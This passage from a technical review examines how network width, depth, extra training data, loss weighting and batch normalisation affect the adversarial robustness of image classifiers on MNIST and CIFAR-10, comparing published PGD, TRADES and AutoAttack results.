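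Li and Li's size 4 network has 4 and 8 filters and 128 hidden units, the same layer sizes as Ding and colleagues' narrowest network, which reached 87.1%. If size 8 doubles each layer, it matches Ding and colleagues' second network, which reached 89.9%. Unless Li and Li used a budget above 0.3, their networks were large enough to do far better, and the training was at fault. Ding and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps with batches of 50, or about 83 epochs, at a low learning rate. In a related MNIST experiment, Li and Li trained for 20 epochs with a learning rate that rises and falls, so a shorter or less gentle schedule may have contributed.

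The smallest network of Mądry and colleagues, with 2 and 4 filters and 64 hidden units, is half as wide as any of these. Even so, a network of that size can represent a useful defence on digits rounded to 0 or 1. The function

f(x) = [ReLU(x − 0.3) − ReLU(x − 0.7)] / 0.4

is 0 for every pixel value up to 0.3 and 1 for every value from 0.7 upwards. The two first-layer filters can compute the two ReLU terms, and the second layer can subtract one from the other. The max pooling between them does no harm, because both terms are largest at the brightest pixel. The rest of the network then receives the same half-resolution digit with or without the attack. Original MNIST digits have some grey pixels, so the defence would be imperfect there, but it would very probably still beat a constant answer.

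Gradient descent may have trouble finding such a solution. Suppose an untrained network computes the linear score from the earlier FGSM example, with 784 weights of +0.01 or −0.01, and a clean image has a margin of 1 in a two-class problem. Without clipping, an attack with a budget of 0.3 moves the score by 2.35, which leaves a margin of −1.35 and a loss of 1.58. A network whose output does not depend on the image has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. Shrinking the weights towards zero therefore lowers the loss, and once the output no longer depends on the image, there may be little gradient left to move the network towards the threshold.

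At a budget of 0.05, the attack moves the same score by only 0.39 and the loss is 0.43, so the network does better by using the image than by ignoring it. This is the argument for warm-up, in which training starts with a small budget and raises it gradually. Ding and colleagues used warm-up to train a network for certification, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.3 over the first 50 of 100 epochs. The network had 97.65% clean accuracy and 3.00% certified error on rounded digits, but the same method had 37.70% certified error on original digits. They did not compare these results with training at a fixed budget, and the network had 16 and 32 filters, so the experiment can't show whether warm-up prevents collapse.

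One could test this directly by training the smallest networks with and without warm-up, using several random seeds, or by starting training with the two threshold filters already in place. If either approach produced a network that clearly beat a constant answer at ε = 0.3, lack of capacity could not be the cause of the collapse. Neither Mądry and colleagues nor Ding and colleagues report such a test. Because the layer sizes match, training is the more likely cause at sizes 4 and 8, but the cause remains unclear for smaller networks.

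### Three widths on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues trained 28-layer wide residual networks against PGD with an l-infinity bound of 8/255, for pixel values between 0 and 1. They tested the networks with ten steps of size 2/255.

| Widening factor | Clean test accuracy, ordinary training | Clean test accuracy, PGD training | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images |
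|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84.4% | 57.1% | 32.4% | 35.0% |
| 1 | 92.5% | 78.4% | 50.4% | 45.5% |
| 4 | 95.0% | 85.4% | 90.3% | 43.2% |

None of these networks collapsed under PGD training, but the narrowest lost 27 points of clean accuracy, compared with about 10 for the widest. This is a milder form of the sacrifice of clean accuracy for robustness that Mądry and colleagues described.

Between width factors 1 and 4, robust accuracy rose by 40 points on the training images but fell by 2.3 points on the test images. Clean test accuracy rose by 7 points, so the wider network kept a smaller share of its correct answers under attack, 51% compared with 58%. All the networks trained for 80,000 steps, or about 205 epochs. A wide network may reach its best robust test accuracy earlier than that, so stopping sooner could change the comparison.

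The fall at factor 4 also depends on the images. Ding and colleagues made versions of CIFAR-10 with pixel values pushed towards 0 or 1. On a strongly altered version (level 8 on their scale), robust test accuracy at the same budget rose from 74.9% at factor 1 to 78.1% at factor 4. Extra width can therefore improve robust accuracy on unseen images when the data make robustness easier to learn.

### Memorising the boxes

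Li and Li offer an explanation for networks that resist attacks on their training images, classify new clean images well and still fail on new attacked images. Start with an ordinary classifier that is accurate but not robust. Around each training image, overwrite its answer with the correct label throughout the allowed region:

f(x) = yᵢ if x lies within δ of training image i, and f_clean(x) otherwise.

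Here δ is the attack budget. The combined classifier makes no robust errors on the training set, but on new images it behaves almost exactly like the ordinary classifier, including under attack.

This kind of memorisation takes fairly few extra parameters. With N training images of D pixel values each, Li and Li prove that a ReLU network can approximate the combined classifier with roughly N·D more parameters than the ordinary one, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that images of different classes are more than 2δ apart. They also prove that, for some data distributions, a classifier that is robust on new images needs a number of parameters that grows exponentially with D. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish that MNIST or CIFAR-10 requires that many.

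For MNIST, N·D is about 47 million. Ding and colleagues reached robust accuracy of 97.9% on training images and 95.2% on test images with 803,000 weights in the main layer, so that network must rely mostly on features that many digits share. For CIFAR-10, N·D is about 154 million. Their widest CIFAR-10 network has far fewer parameters than that, but its robust accuracies of 90.3% on training images and 43.2% on test images look much more like memorisation. Real networks apparently need fewer parameters to memorise than the construction uses.

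Other measurements by Li and Li support the explanation. After adversarial training with l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.1 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the loss around training images was flat within these limits and very steep outside them. During CIFAR-10 training, the steepest gradient within the limit shrank around training images but grew around test images.

They also analysed how a two-layer convolutional network reaches this state on artificial data. Each input has one patch with a signal that identifies the class, and the other patches contain noise. The network first learns part of the signal, enough to classify clean inputs. It then learns the signal more slowly and fits the remaining attacked examples by memorising the noise in each training input. On new attacked inputs, the final network is at best slightly better than guessing.

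The gap between training and test accuracy doesn't necessarily keep growing as networks get wider. In the MNIST series of Ding and colleagues, most of the growth came before factor 1, after which the gap went from 4.2 to 4.8 and then 4.9 points. In *Concave Certificates*, Chu (2026) tested this with only 1,000 MNIST training images, starting from a network with 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 hidden units. Chu varied the width and, separately, the depth from 2 to 6 layers, and ran each setting ten times with attacks in the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms. Neither change made the gap grow dramatically.

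This result fits the levelling-off in the earlier series but is weaker evidence about PGD training. Chu trained with a single gradient step, so label leaking or a curved loss surface could distort the results at large l-infinity budgets. His starting network is also the size at which the gap's growth had already slowed.

Robust accuracy also depends on the number of training images. Ding and colleagues found that PGD training overfitted when they used a small part of the training set. On MNIST, robust test accuracy levelled off at about 27,000 images. On CIFAR-10, it was still rising at the full training set, which suggests that their wider networks were limited more by data than by capacity.

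## Width in adversarially trained residual networks on CIFAR-10

Most work on adversarial training for CIFAR-10, including all the main width experiments, uses wide residual networks with 28 or more layers and an l-infinity budget of 8/255 (on pixels from 0 to 1) for both training and test attacks. Wider networks usually have higher robust accuracy under these conditions, but doubling the width of an already wide network adds only about one or two percentage points. The gain depends on how heavily the training loss penalises instability and on when training stops. Extra training images have a much larger effect than extra width.

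### Correct answers and stable answers

Wu and colleagues found that extra width improves one part of the adversarial training loss and worsens the other. Their main experiments used TRADES, which minimises

L(θ, x, y) + λ · max_{δ∈S} KL( p(x + δ), p(x) ).

Here p(x) is the network's ten class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. At λ = 6, the value in the original TRADES paper, WRN-34-10 had a lower clean loss than WRN-34-1 but a higher divergence. The higher divergence may partly reflect greater confidence, since a network's class probabilities tend to change less under attack when they are all similar.

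The test results show the same split. The counts below, rounded to the nearest 100 images, come from accuracy under 20-step PGD, averaged over three runs at λ = 6.

| Out of 100 test images | WRN-34-1 | WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and stable (robust) | 48 | 54 |
| Correct, but the attack changes the answer | 28 | 31 |
| Wrong and stable | 21 | 13 |
| Wrong, and the attack changes the answer | 3 | 2 |

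The wide network classifies 85 clean images correctly, and the narrow network classifies 76. The wide network is stable on two fewer images than the narrow one (67 compared with 69) but robust on six more.

Stability drops because the wide network has eight fewer stable mistakes, which outweighs its six extra robust images. Extra width did not make correct answers more fragile in this experiment, as the share of them that survives the attack rises slightly, from 62.7% to 63.8%.

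The small number of mistakes that change under attack is also suspicious, because misclassified images often lie near a decision boundary. A likely reason is that standard PGD raises the loss for the true label. If a network has mistaken a cat for a dog, the attack makes "cat" even less likely but does not push the image away from "dog". If Wu and colleagues measured stability with this attack, they overestimated stability, probably by more for the narrow network, which makes more mistakes.

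Ordinary PGD training gives clearer evidence of a loss of stability. With λ = 1 in the general form of the loss, stability fell from 66.48% at width factor 1 to 61.62% at factor 10, and the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack fell from 62.1% to 58.5%. As in Borji's comparison, part of this fall may come from hard images that only the wide network classifies correctly.

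### A heavier penalty for wider networks

Researchers often tune λ on a small network and reuse it on a large one, because training a wide network many times takes a lot of compute. Wu and colleagues tested this practice by training each width with six values of λ. These are some of their TRADES results under 20-step PGD.

| λ | Width factor | Clean accuracy | Perturbation stability | Robust accuracy |
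|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% |
| 6 | 5 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% |
| 6 | 10 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% |
| 12 | 1 | 72.29% | 73.33% | 47.87% |
| 12 | 5 | 81.59% | 72.00% | 55.61% |
| 12 | 10 | 83.59% | 70.18% | 55.98% |
| 18 | 1 | 70.13% | 74.63% | 47.02% |
| 18 | 5 | 79.97% | 73.77% | 55.43% |
| 18 | 10 | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |

Raising λ increased stability and reduced clean accuracy at every width, but wide networks lost less accuracy. Going from λ = 6 to λ = 18 lowered clean accuracy by 6.1 points in the narrowest network and 2.7 in the widest, with similar gains in stability. The best λ therefore rose with width, from 9 at factor 1 to 12 at factor 5 and 18 at factor 10.

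At λ = 6 the widest network is 0.3 points behind the middle one, but it is 0.8 points ahead when each network uses its best λ. Based on their layer sizes, the three networks have about 0.5, 11.5 and 46 million parameters. The first increase in width multiplied the parameters by 25 and added 7.6 points, while the second multiplied them by four and added 0.8.

The small deficit at λ = 6 also seems to depend on the attack. Wu and colleagues tested the same widths with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on differences between logits, and with FAB and Square Attack from AutoAttack. At λ = 6, WRN-34-10 was more robust than WRN-34-5 under all three, by 0.88, 0.55 and 0.85 points respectively. Raising λ to 18 improved the wide network's robustness by 1.4 points under FAB and 0.6 under Carlini–Wagner, compared with 2.1 under PGD. These results support the advice to raise λ with width more strongly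 than the claim that a fixed λ can make a wider network less robust.

For PGD training, the general form of the loss can be rearranged as

(1 − λ) · (clean loss) + λ · (attacked loss).

At λ = 2, the training loss is twice the attacked loss minus the clean loss, so greater confidence on images whose classification an attacker can still change lowers it less. WRN-34-10's robust accuracy rose from 50.12% at λ = 1 to 55.78% at λ = 2, and its clean accuracy hardly changed. The PGD series tested no λ above 2, so the best value for this width may be higher.

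To avoid a separate search for λ at every width, Wu and colleagues proposed Width Adjusted Regularization. The method tunes λ on a thin network and records the final ratio of the clean loss to the robust term, which was 30 in their example. While a wider network trains, the method raises λ if the ratio is below 30 and lowers it if the ratio is above 30. For WRN-34-10, this gave λ = 16.43 and 56.46% accuracy under PGD, and took 50 GPU hours instead of 192 for the manual search. Under AutoAttack, their WRN-34-10 had 54.73% accuracy, compared with 53.08% for the published TRADES network of the same size.

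### Why stability might fall with width

Wu and colleagues explained the loss of stability with a bound on the gradient. An attack of size ε can raise the loss by at most ε times the largest gradient in the allowed region. For a fully connected ReLU network with H layers of width m, they proved that this gradient is at most on the order of √(mH), so the bound doubles when the width quadruples.

The proof relies on neural tangent kernel theory, which describes networks so wide that training barely moves their weights. At the random starting weights, the gradient has an upper bound that grows as √m. If the weights and the input stay close enough to their starting values, the gradient can't change much, so the same kind of bound still applies after training.

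This is weak evidence about real networks. An upper bound can grow while the gradient itself stays the same or falls. The lemma also requires

R/√m + ε ≤ c / (H⁶ (log m)³),

where R limits how far the weights move and c is a small constant. For a network with 34 layers, H⁶ is about 1.5 billion, so the lemma covers only minute perturbations.

Wu and colleagues' measurements are better evidence. During TRADES training on CIFAR-10, they recorded the largest gradient during each ten-step attack, and it was generally larger in wider networks. Khromov and Singh found smaller Lipschitz constants in wide networks that already fit their data, but the two results are compatible. Khromov and Singh used ordinary training and measured the network's output, whereas Wu and colleagues measured the gradient of the loss near attacked images.

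### Which layers to widen

A width factor applies to all three stages of a wide residual network, but in WRN-34-10 the last stage has about 35 of the 46 million parameters. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) varied the width of one stage at a time, using factors of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and kept the other two stages at 10. They trained each network with ten-step PGD and tested it with twenty-step PGD.

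Narrowing either of the first two stages lowered robust accuracy until the factor reached 4, and a further cut to 2 made little difference. Narrowing the last stage to a factor of 4 raised robust accuracy. With factors of 10, 10 and 4, the network had 17.05 million parameters and 54.99% robust accuracy, compared with about 52% for the standard WRN-34-10. Cutting the last stage further, to a factor of 2, lowered robust accuracy again.

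Based on the layer sizes, the smaller network also needs about 28% fewer multiplications per image. Its higher robust accuracy therefore can't come from extra parameters or computation.

Huang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they varied depth. They trained all 125 combinations of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 blocks per stage, and the five most robust networks had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The standard arrangement of five blocks per stage ranked 45th. Networks with about 20 million parameters differed in robustness by as much as six points, so at that size the arrangement of layers mattered more than a moderate change in parameter count would.

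They then scaled the 10-10-4 arrangement up and down.

| Scale | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.07 million | 80.61% | 50.90% | 63.1% |
| 0.5 | 4.27 million | 84.31% | 54.07% | 64.1% |
| 1 | 17.05 million | 87.00% | 54.99% | 63.2% |
| 1.5 | 38.33 million | 87.68% | 55.33% | 63.1% |
| 2 | 68.12 million | 88.12% | 55.35% | 62.8% |

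The last column, calculated from the two before it, hardly changes. A 64-fold increase in parameters raised robust accuracy by 4.5 points, almost entirely because the larger networks classified more clean images correctly. Most of the gain came from the first doubling of width.

At the largest scale, Huang and colleagues compared their arrangement with WRN-34-12, a uniformly wide network with a similar parameter count (66.46 million). After PGD training, their network was 2.3 points more accurate under 20-step PGD but only 0.85 points more accurate under AutoAttack. With three other training methods, its advantage under AutoAttack was between 0.6 and 1.6 points. The comparison is not entirely fair despite the similar parameter counts, because the early stages process larger grids, and the layer sizes imply that the rearranged network needs about twice as many multiplications per image.

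Their theoretical explanation also uses a Lipschitz bound. For layers with independent Gaussian weights of standard deviation σ_j, it is the product over all layers of

(√h_{j−1} + √h_j) · σ_j,

where h_j is the width of layer j. If σ_j stays fixed, wider layers give a larger bound. But if the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√h, as they do under common starting schemes, the width cancels and each layer contributes the same factor at any width. The bound also suggests that narrowing any stage should help, which is not what happened. In their measurements, narrowing the first stage made that stage's own output less sensitive to attack but did not make the whole network less sensitive.

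### Width against depth

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, ran the most complete comparison of width and depth. They used ordinary PGD training on every combination of four depths and three width factors, once with CIFAR-10 alone and once with 500,000 extra images that a separate classifier had labelled, taken from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection.

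For each setting, they trained two networks and kept the one that did better on a validation set. Their test attack combined two versions of Auto-PGD with a targeted attack that had ten restarts of 200 steps, so these robust accuracies are more reliable than 20-step PGD results.

| Layers | Factor 10 | Factor 15 | Factor 20 | Factor 10, extra photos | Factor 15, extra photos | Factor 20, extra photos |
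|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80% | 51.79% | 51.78% | 58.41% | 59.81% | 59.90% |
| 34 | 51.18% | 51.12% | 52.91% | 58.52% | 59.61% | 60.90% |
| 40 | 51.89% | 52.18% | 53.19% | 59.47% | 60.44% | 60.97% |
| 46 | 52.02% | 52.74% | 53.24% | 59.40% | 60.56% | 61.14% |

Doubling the width factor from 10 to 20 helped at every depth, by 1.0 to 1.7 points without the extra photographs and by 1.5 to 2.4 points with them. Ten runs of WRN-28-10 varied by about ±0.23 points, so the gains from doubling are much larger than the variation between runs, although some differences between neighbouring widths are not.

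Clean accuracy doesn't explain these gains. With the extra photographs, doubling the width raised clean accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.7 points, much less than it raised robust accuracy, so the attack must have turned fewer of the wide networks' correct predictions into errors. This differs from the results for Wu and colleagues' PGD-trained networks, perhaps partly because of the extra data and careful stopping. Since Gowal and colleagues used λ = 1 at every width, a larger λ might have helped their widest networks even more.

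With about the same number of parameters, a deeper network can be more robust than a wider one. WRN-46-15 has about 147 million parameters and WRN-28-20 about 146 million, calculated from their layer sizes, and each took about five hours to train. The deeper WRN-46-15 had higher robust accuracy, by 0.96 percentage points without extra photographs and 0.66 points with them.

Gowal and colleagues added blocks to all three stages at once, so a benefit in the first two stages may have outweighed any loss in the third. Their result may therefore be compatible with the finding of Huang and colleagues that depth in the last stage does harm. Nobody has tested this explanation by repeating the stage-by-stage search with the stronger attack and the same training method.

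Gowal and colleagues also trained one WRN-70-16 with MART, a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified images. The network had 71.08% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 60.63% under their stronger attack. 20-step PGD can therefore overstate a large network's robustness by about ten percentage points, even after adversarial training.

### Robust overfitting

During adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter studied this problem, called robust overfitting, in 2020. They found that early stopping, which means using the network saved at its best point in training, could improve ordinary PGD training about as much as newer training methods did. Gowal and colleagues report that Rice, Wong and Kolter also found that wider networks had higher robust accuracy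 despite robust overfitting.

The robust accuracy lost by training past the best checkpoint can exceed the gain from doubling the width. When Huang and colleagues trained WRN-34-12 with TRADES, its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 51.83% at the best checkpoint to 48.48% at the end. With 500,000 extra images and a related training method, it fell only from 60.96% to 60.90%, even though training lasted four times as long. Extra data appears to prevent most of this loss.

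Gowal and colleagues found that longer training didn't help even with early stopping. WRN-28-10 reached 50.80% robust accuracy in a 200-epoch run and 50.16% in a 400-epoch run. With extra photographs, 400 epochs worked best, and training for 800 lowered robust accuracy by 1.4 points. Weight averaging, which tests the network with a running average of its recent parameters instead of the latest ones, raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points without extra data and made the exact stopping time less important.

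Wu and colleagues traced the fall in robust accuracy late in training to perturbation stability, since clean accuracy did not fall. They stressed that this is separate from the effect of width. Wide networks also had a higher divergence term on the training images, which overfitting cannot explain.

However, robust overfitting could explain the 2.3-point decline that Ding and colleagues saw in their widest CIFAR-10 network, since WRN-34-12 lost more than that between its best and last checkpoints.

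### Larger networks and more images

Since 2020, the highest robust accuracies have come from training on far more images than CIFAR-10 contains. Researchers first added photographs from other collections, then used diffusion models and similar generators to produce millions of new images of the ten classes. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how network size and the number and quality of generated images jointly affect robust accuracy.

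They trained eight wide residual networks, with between 6 and 316 million parameters, on between 5 and 100 million generated images. For images of a given quality, they fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. More parameters reduce only the first term and more images only the second. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images. It falls as the generated images become more like real ones.

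The fit also gives the best way to divide training computation between parameters and images. With one of the better generators, the best use of ten times as much computation is about three times as many parameters and 3.3 times as many images. With the worst generator tested, another version of the analysis gave 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as many images, because poor images are less useful.

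By this standard, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Wang and colleagues trained that network, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters, in 2023. With the same amount of training computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters on more images, and it was 0.9 points more robust. Their most robust network, a WRN-94-16, was trained on 500 million samples and had 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack.

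The table lists these results beside those of Gowal and colleagues, who used TRADES, weight averaging and a smoother activation function for their final networks. The parameter count for WRN-94-16 is calculated from its layer sizes.

| Year | Network | Parameters | Extra training images | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | WRN-70-16 | 267 million | None | 57.20% |
| 2020 | WRN-28-10 | 36 million | Photographs | 62.80% |
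| 2020 | WRN-70-16 | 267 million | Photographs | 65.88% |
| 2023 | WRN-70-16 | 267 million | Generated | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WRN-82-8 | 79 million | Generated | 71.59% |
| 2024 | WRN-94-16 | 366 million | Generated | 73.71% |

The three WRN-70-16 networks are the same size, but their accuracy rises by 13.5 points as the training images change. Adding the photographs accounts for 8.7 of those points. The step to generated images accounts for most of the other 4.8, although some training details changed too. By comparison, going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 in 2020 gained 3.1 points with more than seven times as many parameters. Similarly, in the grid of depths and widths, the photographs added 7.3 to 8.5 points at every size, while going from the smallest network to the largest added less than three.

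The gains from size and data also depend on each other. Extra width helped more when extra photographs were available, and a small network may be unable to make full use of hundreds of millions of images. The share of the total gain credited to each would therefore depend on which was increased first.

The scaling formula is limited evidence about width. It treats a wide, shallow network and a narrow, deep one as equivalent if they have the same number of parameters, but Gowal and colleagues found a difference of almost a point between two such networks. Bartoldson and colleagues also used the same TRADES weight, 5, at every size. If wider networks need a larger weight even with plentiful data, the formula may underestimate what the largest networks could achieve.

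The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however large the network. To find out why, Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their team the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. They judged 727 of these images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or made the image look like another class. Assuming that people would recognise all the images the network got right, they estimated average human accuracy at 90.46%. A budget of 8/255 may therefore be too large for any classifier to reach 100%. Reaching human accuracy by scaling alone would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about a billion times as many as they used for their most robust network.

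### Why a leaderboard cannot isolate width

RobustBench, a public leaderboard started in 2020, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Before the 2024 scaling experiments, its highest accuracy for CIFAR-10 at this budget was 71.07%, from a modified wide residual network. WRN-94-16 reached 73.71%, a record in 2024 that later entries may have passed.

Large networks have long ranked near the top of such tables, but this doesn't show that their size is the reason. Researchers who aim for a record usually combine the newest training method, the most data and the largest network they can train. They rarely train a narrow network the same way, so the tables lack the comparison needed to measure the effect of width.

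Entries of the same size differ considerably in robustness because of other choices. Four research groups trained WRN-28-10 with extra photographs between 2019 and 2020, and their AutoAttack accuracies ranged from 56.29% to 60.04%. The WRN-28-10 of Gowal and colleagues reached 62.80%. This spread of 6.5 points at the same width and depth is several times the effect of doubling the width.

With 28 layers and extra photographs, increasing the width factor from 10 to 20 raised robust accuracy by 1.5 points in the grid of Gowal and colleagues. The gain was 1.8 points, from 60.02% to 61.84% under AutoAttack, when Wu and colleagues adjusted λ to each width. Leaderboard rankings can obscure this benefit because the networks can differ in more than width. For example, WRN-82-8 overtook WRN-70-16 with half the width factor, but it is also deeper and was trained on more images.

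## Batch normalisation and vulnerability

Widening an ordinarily trained network usually raises both its clean and robust accuracy. Batch normalisation also tends to raise clean accuracy, but in most tests on CIFAR-10 it lowers robust accuracy, in one case by 17 percentage points. The harm is clearest at small perturbation budgets. At larger budgets, plain attacks can fail so often on batch-normalised networks that they appear more robust than networks without batch normalisation. Batch normalisation seems to make little difference in adversarial training on attacked images alone.

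### What the layer computes

Let h be the weighted sum that enters a unit, and let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of h over the current training batch. Batch normalisation replaces h with

h̃ = γ · (h − μ) / √(σ² + c) + β,

where c is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are parameters that the network learns. In a convolutional layer, each channel has one mean and one variance, taken over all the images in the batch and all positions in the grid.

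During training, an image's output therefore depends on the other images in its batch. At test time the network may have to classify a single image, so it uses stored averages instead of the batch's mean and variance. After each training batch, the program updates the stored mean μ̂ to (1 − τ)μ̂ + τμ, where μ is the batch mean and τ is small, and updates the stored variance in the same way.

When batch normalisation uses stored averages, it only multiplies h by one fixed number and adds another. If the stored mean is 2, the stored standard deviation is 0.5, γ is 1 and β is 0, it turns h into 2h − 4. A convolutional or fully connected layer just before it could do the same by doubling its weights and adjusting its bias. Batch normalisation then does not let the network represent any new functions at test time, so any effect it has on robustness comes from changing the weights that training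 produces.

### VGG and wide residual networks on CIFAR-10

In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) trained networks on clean images with and without batch normalisation. One was VGG8, a plain eight-layer convolutional network from a family designed without batch normalisation. The other was WRN-28-10. They used Fixup, a way of choosing a residual network's starting weights, to train it with only one batch normalisation layer, just before the classification layer.

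| Network | Clean | Gaussian noise | PGD, l-infinity | PGD, l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG8 without the layer | 87.9% | 79% | 52.9% | 65.6% |
| VGG8 with the layer | 88.7% | 73% | 35.7% | 59.7% |
| WRN-28-10 with Fixup | 94.6% | 69% | 20.3% | 9.4% |
| WRN-28-10 with batch normalisation | 95.9% | 58% | 14.9% | 8.3% |

The l-infinity budget of 0.03 applied to standardised inputs. Galloway and colleagues set the valid range for CIFAR-10 from −2 to 2, so 0.03 is 0.75% of the range, or about 2 levels out of 255. This is a quarter of the usual 8/255, which explains why ordinarily trained networks kept so much accuracy.

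A change in clean accuracy can't explain the loss of robustness, because batch normalisation raised clean accuracy. Under the l-infinity attack, 60% of VGG8's correct answers stayed correct without batch normalisation, and 40% did with it.

Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in standardised units, or about 32 levels, lowered accuracy more in both batch-normalised networks, which supports the same conclusion. Random noise is a much weaker test than an attack, but gradient masking cannot affect it because it does not rely on gradients.

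The l2 results for VGG8 are less reliable. Galloway and colleagues set the l2 budget to 0.03 times the square root of the number of inputs, which is the l2 length of a perturbation that changes every input by 0.03. Every perturbation allowed in the l-infinity attack is therefore also within the l2 budget, so a perfect l2 attack would leave accuracy no higher than the l-infinity attack did. Instead, accuracy was 12.7 points higher under the l2 attack without batch normalisation and 24.0 points higher with it. The l2 attack must have missed many adversarial examples, so the 5.9-point gap between the two networks is a poor measure of the true difference.

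### Perceptrons on MNIST

A single batch normalisation layer can reduce robustness. Galloway and colleagues trained a perceptron with two hidden layers of 392 units on MNIST, applying batch normalisation to one hidden layer or to neither. Clean accuracy was about 98% either way. Under a 100-step l-infinity attack with a budget of 0.1, accuracy was 66.7% without batch normalisation and 22.9% with it. If they standardised the digits as in their other experiments, this budget is equivalent to about 0.03 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

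Weight decay reduced the harm from batch normalisation but did not remove it. On digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, with hidden layers enlarged to match, accuracy under the same attack was 53.2% without batch normalisation and 8.6% with it. Strong weight decay raised these figures to 87.9% and 66.2%. It also lowered clean accuracy, by about two points in the normalised network and 0.6 in the other.

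Another MNIST experiment varied depth and batch size in fully connected networks with 384 units per hidden layer. The learning rate was proportional to the batch size, so larger batches meant fewer but larger steps. Batch-normalised networks became untrainable beyond a certain depth. Increasing the batch size raised this limit at first, but it soon levelled off near the theoretical prediction of about 40 layers.

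Batch-normalised networks of up to about 25 layers still classified clean digits well, but those trained with larger batches were less robust. Networks without batch normalisation could be both accurate and robust. They trained for 40 epochs instead of 10 because they learned more slowly, but training the batch-normalised networks for 40 epochs gave a similar pattern.

It is unclear how depth affects the robustness of the networks without batch normalisation. The paper's main text reports that their robustness rose with depth, but an appendix reports little or no relationship. Because every network had the same width, the experiment can't show whether width changes how much batch normalisation harms robustness.

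### When the ranking reverses

Lee and Chandrakasan compared a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with a version that had batch normalisation after each convolutional layer. They trained both without weight decay. The attacks had an l-infinity budget of 4/255, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The repaired attacks correct for near-zero loss and switching units.

| Attack | Without batch normalisation | With batch normalisation |
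|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 19.50% | 28.66% |
| Repaired FGSM | 8.74% | 6.89% |
| Plain PGD | 2.55% | 6.26% |
| Repaired PGD | 1.67% | 0.07% |

The batch-normalised network looks more robust than the one without batch normalisation under both plain attacks, but less robust under both repaired ones. Most of the change comes from near-zero loss. Aiming PGD at the second most likely class lowered accuracy by 6.16 points with batch normalisation and 0.87 points without it. So batch normalisation hampered plain PGD here at least as much as quadrupling the width did (4.51 points).

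This pair is good evidence that a failed attack can reverse the ranking, but weak evidence of how much batch normalisation harms robustness. After the repairs, 167 of 10,000 test images remained robust without batch normalisation and 7 with it, so robust accuracy is close to zero for both networks. The networks also had different starting learning rates, 0.1 with batch normalisation and 0.01 without, and the higher rate may have contributed to the larger margins.

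*Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2020) found a similar reversal between FGSM and PGD. For a 16-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10, batch normalisation raised accuracy under FGSM at l-infinity 4/255 from 23.26% to 51.28%. Under PGD at 1/255, it lowered accuracy from 63.18% to 56.05%. Benz et al. had expected FGSM to fail more often on the batch-normalised network because that network's loss is less linear around each image.

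Galloway and colleagues still found the harm with plain PGD, most likely because their perturbation budget was small. At about 2/255, VGG8 kept enough accuracy for a real difference of many points to appear, and only very frequent attack failures could have hidden it. At 4/255, Lee and Chandrakasan's networks had almost no true robustness left, so a few points of attack failure determined their ranking. Training without weight decay probably made the failures worse.

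If plain PGD also fails more often on Galloway and colleagues' batch-normalised networks, then batch normalisation harms robustness more than they reported. Their l2 results suggest this may be the case, but nobody has run the repaired attack on those networks.

Plain PGD can sometimes detect the harm from batch normalisation at a budget of 4/255. Lee and Chandrakasan tested an 11-layer VGG network on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Under plain PGD, its accuracy was 7.94% without batch normalisation and 0.64% with it. Under the repaired attack, the corresponding accuracies were 4.22% and 0.48%. Both versions were trained at the same learning rate.

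Lee and Chandrakasan also widened their batch-normalised CIFAR-10 network. As in the networks without batch normalisation, plain attacks exaggerated the advantage of width, and the repairs reduced it.

### Growing gradients

Galloway and colleagues linked the vulnerability to a 2019 theory of batch normalisation by Yang, Pennington and colleagues. They showed that gradients grow exponentially with the number of layers in a batch-normalised network with random starting weights. Batch normalisation divides each unit's input by its standard deviation across the batch, so a small standard deviation magnifies both the signal and any perturbation. For example, dividing by a standard deviation of 0.1 multiplies both by ten.

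As with width, a larger gradient reduces the distance to the nearest error only if it grows by a larger factor than the logit margin. The theory concerns the gradient at the start of training, before the network has meaningful margins.

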